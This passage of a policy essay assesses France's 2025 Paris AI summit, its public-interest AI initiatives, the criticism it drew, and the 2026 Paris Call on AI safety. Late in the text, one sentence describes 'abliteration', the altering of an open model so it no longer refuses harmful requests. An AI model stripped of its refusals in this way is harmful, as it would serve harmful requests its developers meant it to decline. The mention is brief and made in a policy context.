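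Community data is the hardest case, because the public interest may call for less sharing. Bdeir gives the example, reported by The Next Web, of missionary Bible translations in some Indigenous languages, which developers use as training data without waiting for the communities' agreement. To prevent this kind of use, the Amazon project keeps its data inside the territory. Such data would fall outside the French state's definition of a commons, although other communities could still reuse the software that protects it.

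Tisné recalled in Delhi that the planners of the Paris summit had often discussed how to combine open-source tools with tighter control over data. He mentioned the Māori view, as he understood it, that information about Māori culture is itself part of that culture. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official, thought the rules would have to differ by field, because farmers gain from pooled data about their area while patients may not want to share their records. Bouverot suggested that a trusted institution could hold health data and release it to researchers but not to insurers. She said living artists could have a right to refuse the use of their work for training while older cultural material stayed available, but she was not sure she had a solution beyond that. Bdeir concedes that none of the organisations she has funded has fully settled who owns the data, though she regards building the question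 into their projects as part of the work.

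## Was it symbolic, and how did French officials answer?

People doubted the Paris summit would achieve much before it produced its Statement. On the opening day, 10 February 2025, Axios (2025) reported growing concern that it would lead to little concrete action, and French deputies had pressed the organisers on the same point five days earlier. Other critics said public-interest AI was a cover for selling France to investors, or that France had pushed safety aside. Both the evidence for these complaints and the French answers to them vary a good deal.

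### Talk, and a text that bound nobody

At the National Assembly hearing on 5 February, committee chairman Bruno Fuchs reminded Bouverot that she had recently spoken of a foundation for public-interest AI with €2.5 billion over five years, and asked for details. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she named two "concrete initiatives", the foundation and a coalition for sustainable AI, but gave no amount for either. Céline Calvez, from Macron's own party, asked what concrete conclusion she hoped for. Bouverot answered that the summit's purpose was too broad to sum up in one point, and that the priority was to create momentum in each field, through action or by bringing people closer to consensus.

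Almost any well-attended meeting creates momentum, so that part of her answer is hard to test. The two initiatives are a better reply because both were created. France launched Current AI with its partners at the summit, and a year later Macron said the sustainability coalition had more than 200 supporters, according to Digital Watch. But the €2.5 billion turned out to be more like a fundraising target, and Current AI started with $400 million in commitments.

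Deputies also asked whether an earlier shared resource had lasted. Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked what had become of Bloom, an open language model that a thousand researchers had worked on with support from the CNRS, France's national research centre. Fuchs asked whether it still existed, remarking that people can make dazzling announcements. Bouverot said it did. "No, I checked yesterday!" Chikirou called out. Bouverot replied that Bloom was still on Hugging Face, where researchers used it.

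Bouverot's answer was reasonable, since an open model does not disappear when the news coverage stops. Still, Chikirou recalled that in 2023 a CNRS researcher had said that, thanks to Bloom, French AI had no reason to envy ChatGPT. By 2025, a deputy interested in the subject could not find Bloom. An open model can still fall out of use if nobody improves it, and Bouverot did not say who would pay for that work.

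Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist, came closest to asking about this when he asked how anyone could guarantee that open-source AI would stay open under financial pressure. Bouverot's next answers were about energy and public services, but Tabaka, the Google executive, took up the question. He said the main issue was being able to change cloud provider, because an open model that only one supplier offers still locks its users in. His warning is useful, but it doesn't address the financial pressure Pribetich asked about.

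Guillaume Bigot, of the far-right National Rally, had apparently dismissed the summit as a "simple causerie" (a mere chat), though the record contains the phrase only in a reply by Nocetti, the foreign ministry adviser, who was speaking for himself. Nocetti said that France was contributing to existing international bodies and also creating new forms of discussion to gain some influence on these subjects. Earlier he had counted more than 300 AI governance initiatives and said France hoped to break deadlocks and propose a model, as had happened with the oceans and the internet. He defended discussion as a way to gain influence, which is a fair aim for diplomacy, but he did not deny that the summit was mostly discussion.

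After the summit, critics turned to the Statement. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague and unambitious. Creative Commons made a similar complaint about the *Paris Charter*, arguing that it said all the right things but had few endorsements and no meaningful steps towards implementation. An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) thought the leaders should have talked more about access to computing power and about fair terms between large technology companies and smaller countries, especially in the Global South.

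Neither Bouverot nor Nocetti claimed at the hearing that the Statement would bind anyone. Bouverot had described it in advance as reflecting a consensus, so the critics and the organisers agreed that it was not binding. The criticism is awkward for Bouverot because in 2024 she had wanted governments to move on from voluntary commitments, and most of the Statement was weaker than a commitment. She could answer that the two initiatives provided the action. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, offered a different defence in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). She was confident that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress.

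### A sales pitch for France

The best evidence that France used the summit to promote itself is Macron's speech on the evening of 10 February. He told an audience of investors and entrepreneurs that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and added, "And this is exactly what this summit is about." He mentioned public interest once, in a list of the next day's subjects ("how to protect public interest and so on"). He was much more specific about data centres, saying that France had identified 35 sites for them and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. With so much nuclear power available, he said, investors could "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to speed up permits in the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral.

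The €109 billion Macron announced was private investment from France and abroad. The newsletter Cafétech reported that €50 billion would come from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian fund Brookfield, together nearly two thirds of the total. It likened the summit to Choose France, the event Macron created to attract foreign companies, and predicted that people would probably remember only the €109 billion. It also rejected the Élysée's comparison with Stargate, the American data-centre project, because Stargate was a single initiative, while the French figure combined many separate announcements.

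Current AI's $400 million is less than half of one per cent of the €109 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since data centre investors expect to earn money while Current AI's partners are giving theirs away, and a good speech dataset costs far less than a data centre. But Macron did not connect the two in the speech, as he could have done by, for example, reserving some of the new computing capacity for public-interest projects.

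Several analysts shared Cafétech's impression. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, called the summit "a successful fundraiser" and an occasion for Macron to present his third way between America and China. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the summit's emphasis on competition and growth as a significant change in AI policymaking.

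"Cover" is too strong a word, because the French did not hide their commercial aims, and Bouverot had told the deputies about them. France gave a better answer a year later, at the summit in Delhi. In her speech there, published as Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), Bouverot said that Current AI was meant to support open datasets, open-source tools and "whatever will not be funded by VCs [venture capitalists] and private funders". On this view, promoting both is consistent, because investors pay for what makes a profit and Current AI pays for useful things that do not.

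That answer is coherent and fits the economic case for open data, but its two halves differ greatly in scale. According to Digital Watch, Macron said in Delhi that France was delivering the investments announced in Paris, and gave a figure of 58 billion for 2025. Current AI's news there was its translation device, a partnership with Bhashini.

Mozilla took the most favourable view. Its chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, who had sat on the summit's steering committee, wrote, "These aren't just words." She listed Current AI, the safety-tools project ROOST and the €109 billion as signs of momentum for "Public AI", which she defined as infrastructure beyond purely profit-driven AI. Data centres paid for by investment funds don't obviously belong on that list.

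Creative Commons was more guarded. It welcomed Current AI and the variety of civil society groups in Paris, but found the political statements about public interest "repeated but vague" and the talk of regional superiority "mildly disheartening". It worried most about funding, arguing that philanthropy could not sustain what was becoming public infrastructure and that governments should themselves invest in computing power, training and openly licensed datasets.

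The AI researcher Abeba Birhane spoke on a public-interest panel at the summit. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she called the summit progress in the right direction but said it had overlooked market concentration, corporate power and state surveillance. She also doubted the idea of public-interest AI itself, which in practice often means giving the public more AI or giving companies better data. A large, representative health dataset could enrich a profit-first company without helping patients. She would put more effort into independent audits, public databases of their results, and ways for people to refuse AI systems.

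French officials acknowledged the problem of concentration: the Élysée's press kit lists it, the Statement mentions it, and Nocetti told the deputies that AI was strengthening large companies that already controlled data, chips, computing power and talent. In Delhi, Macron remarked that "big tech got even bigger" over the year. But his answer was to build European competitors such as Mistral, which would give governments more suppliers to choose from without giving the public any more say over them. Birhane goes too far when she writes that technical solutions of this kind are never developed outside corporate silos, since Swiss public institutions built Apertus. Her point about who gains from better data is much harder to answer, and neither Macron nor Bouverot addressed it in Delhi.

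### Safety pushed aside

Some of the best-known AI researchers made this complaint. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks, on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he added, Axios reported. A leaked draft of the Statement did not address catastrophic risks, which computer scientist Stuart Russell called "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

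Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke of a "missed opportunity". Euronews reported that he wanted the next summit to address the risks of AI, keeping democracies in the lead, and the coming economic upheaval. In the statement published by Anthropic, he asked governments to start measuring AI's effect on the labour market.

The texts support the critics. Cafétech counted eighteen mentions of risk in the Bletchley Park declaration, while the Paris declaration had three sentences on safety. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford argued that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the International AI Safety Report, a 298-page evidence review chaired by Bengio and written by about 100 experts. France was one of more than 30 countries that had supported the report.

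Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, though they thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance. A commentator for Tech Policy Press called such threats far-fetched and complained that they had crowded out almost every other concern at the Seoul summit.

Bouverot had already given the French answer at the hearing. She said that the more people understood AI and experimented with it, the more they would see that it was "not science fiction" but a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. She wanted to demystify AI and reduce people's fears of it. This may reassure an office worker who has never used a chatbot, but it does not answer Bengio, because a concrete tool can still be dangerous and his warning was about evidence on systems that companies were already building.

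French officials could have replied more strongly by saying that shared safety tools would make safety part of the commons. Bouverot had argued in 2024 for publishing the results of safety tests, and ROOST was to let anyone run safety checks on a dataset before training a model on it. The Statement's signatories did include audit in the Platform's work, but mentioned it in only one word.

### From child protection to the Paris Call

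Over the following year, Bouverot spoke about safety mainly in relation to children. In October 2025 she told Context's *Q&A* that people had first thought social media was harmless, then discovered that it hurt young people. She said AI was still in its infancy, so governments should act now. She applied this argument to age limits and protection from harmful content, though Bengio could have used it to call for early action on the risks that worried him.

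She did not mention Current AI or shared datasets in the published interview, and cited €200 billion of investment announced in Paris as an example of how Europe was encouraging innovation. This may mean little, because the journalist asked about regulation, jobs and children, the editors shortened her answers, and she had spoken that same week on a panel about public-interest AI that Tisné moderated.

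In Delhi in February 2026, Bouverot again presented safety as a matter of age verification and cyberbullying, and Macron promoted his plan to ban social networks for children under 15. He gave Current AI one sentence. Bouverot said more about shared resources, reporting that France's Health Data Hub and Indian partners had signed an agreement. She expected it to let researchers transfer health data across borders while protecting privacy, which she thought would be a world first. Health was the Élysée's main example in 2025, so the agreement could be a real step towards what it promised, although the work is not being done through Current AI.

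Macron returned to the risks of the most advanced models on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists loss of control over AI among the risks. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and where they are dangerous, and to build in ways of shutting them down, even during training. These commitments are much closer to what Bengio and Amodei had asked for than anything in the 2025 Statement. Anthropic signed the Call, and Bengio's organisation LawZero supported it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

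The Call also revives the idea of audit as a shared resource. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a "publicly accessible shared repository", which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. A regulator in Sierra Leone, whose government signed, could then examine a model's test results without running the tests. The signatories do not say who will host or pay for the repository, or when it will be ready. The same gaps made the Platform hard to judge in February 2025.

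The signatories recognise the danger of "abliteration", which alters a downloaded open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they want to preserve the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. In 2025 France had mostly presented openness as an advantage.

The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc, writing on 10 November, counted six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding Sakana AI. Britain's signature matters because it had refused to sign the 2025 Statement, partly over security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only two of the Platform's nine founding members, France and Finland, are on the Dutch list, so most of the governments promising a shared repository had not promised shared AI resources in 2025. The signatories credit the Seoul summit's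 groundwork but do not mention the Paris summit.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Macron had responded to criticism about neglecting safety with another political declaration, which left him open to the older criticism that such declarations aren't binding.

### A European laboratory

On 2 December 2026, France and six other EU countries launched a much better-funded project. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes the European Future AI Initiative as an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. It is to start with over €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years, more than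 twice what Current AI announced at its launch. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, so these sums are still commitments.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. This figure is specific, whereas France's plans for public-interest AI had been vague about computing power, but it is for one European laboratory. The laboratory's founders say they will work on the basis of "open science". If that includes publishing models and training data as well as papers, a university in Nairobi could build on the results. But the stated aims are to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, keep talented researchers in Europe and produce new European start-ups.

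The laboratory's seven founding countries include Italy, which had held back from joining the Platform. France, Germany and Finland helped found both projects, but none of the Platform's African, Asian or Latin American founders helped found the laboratory.
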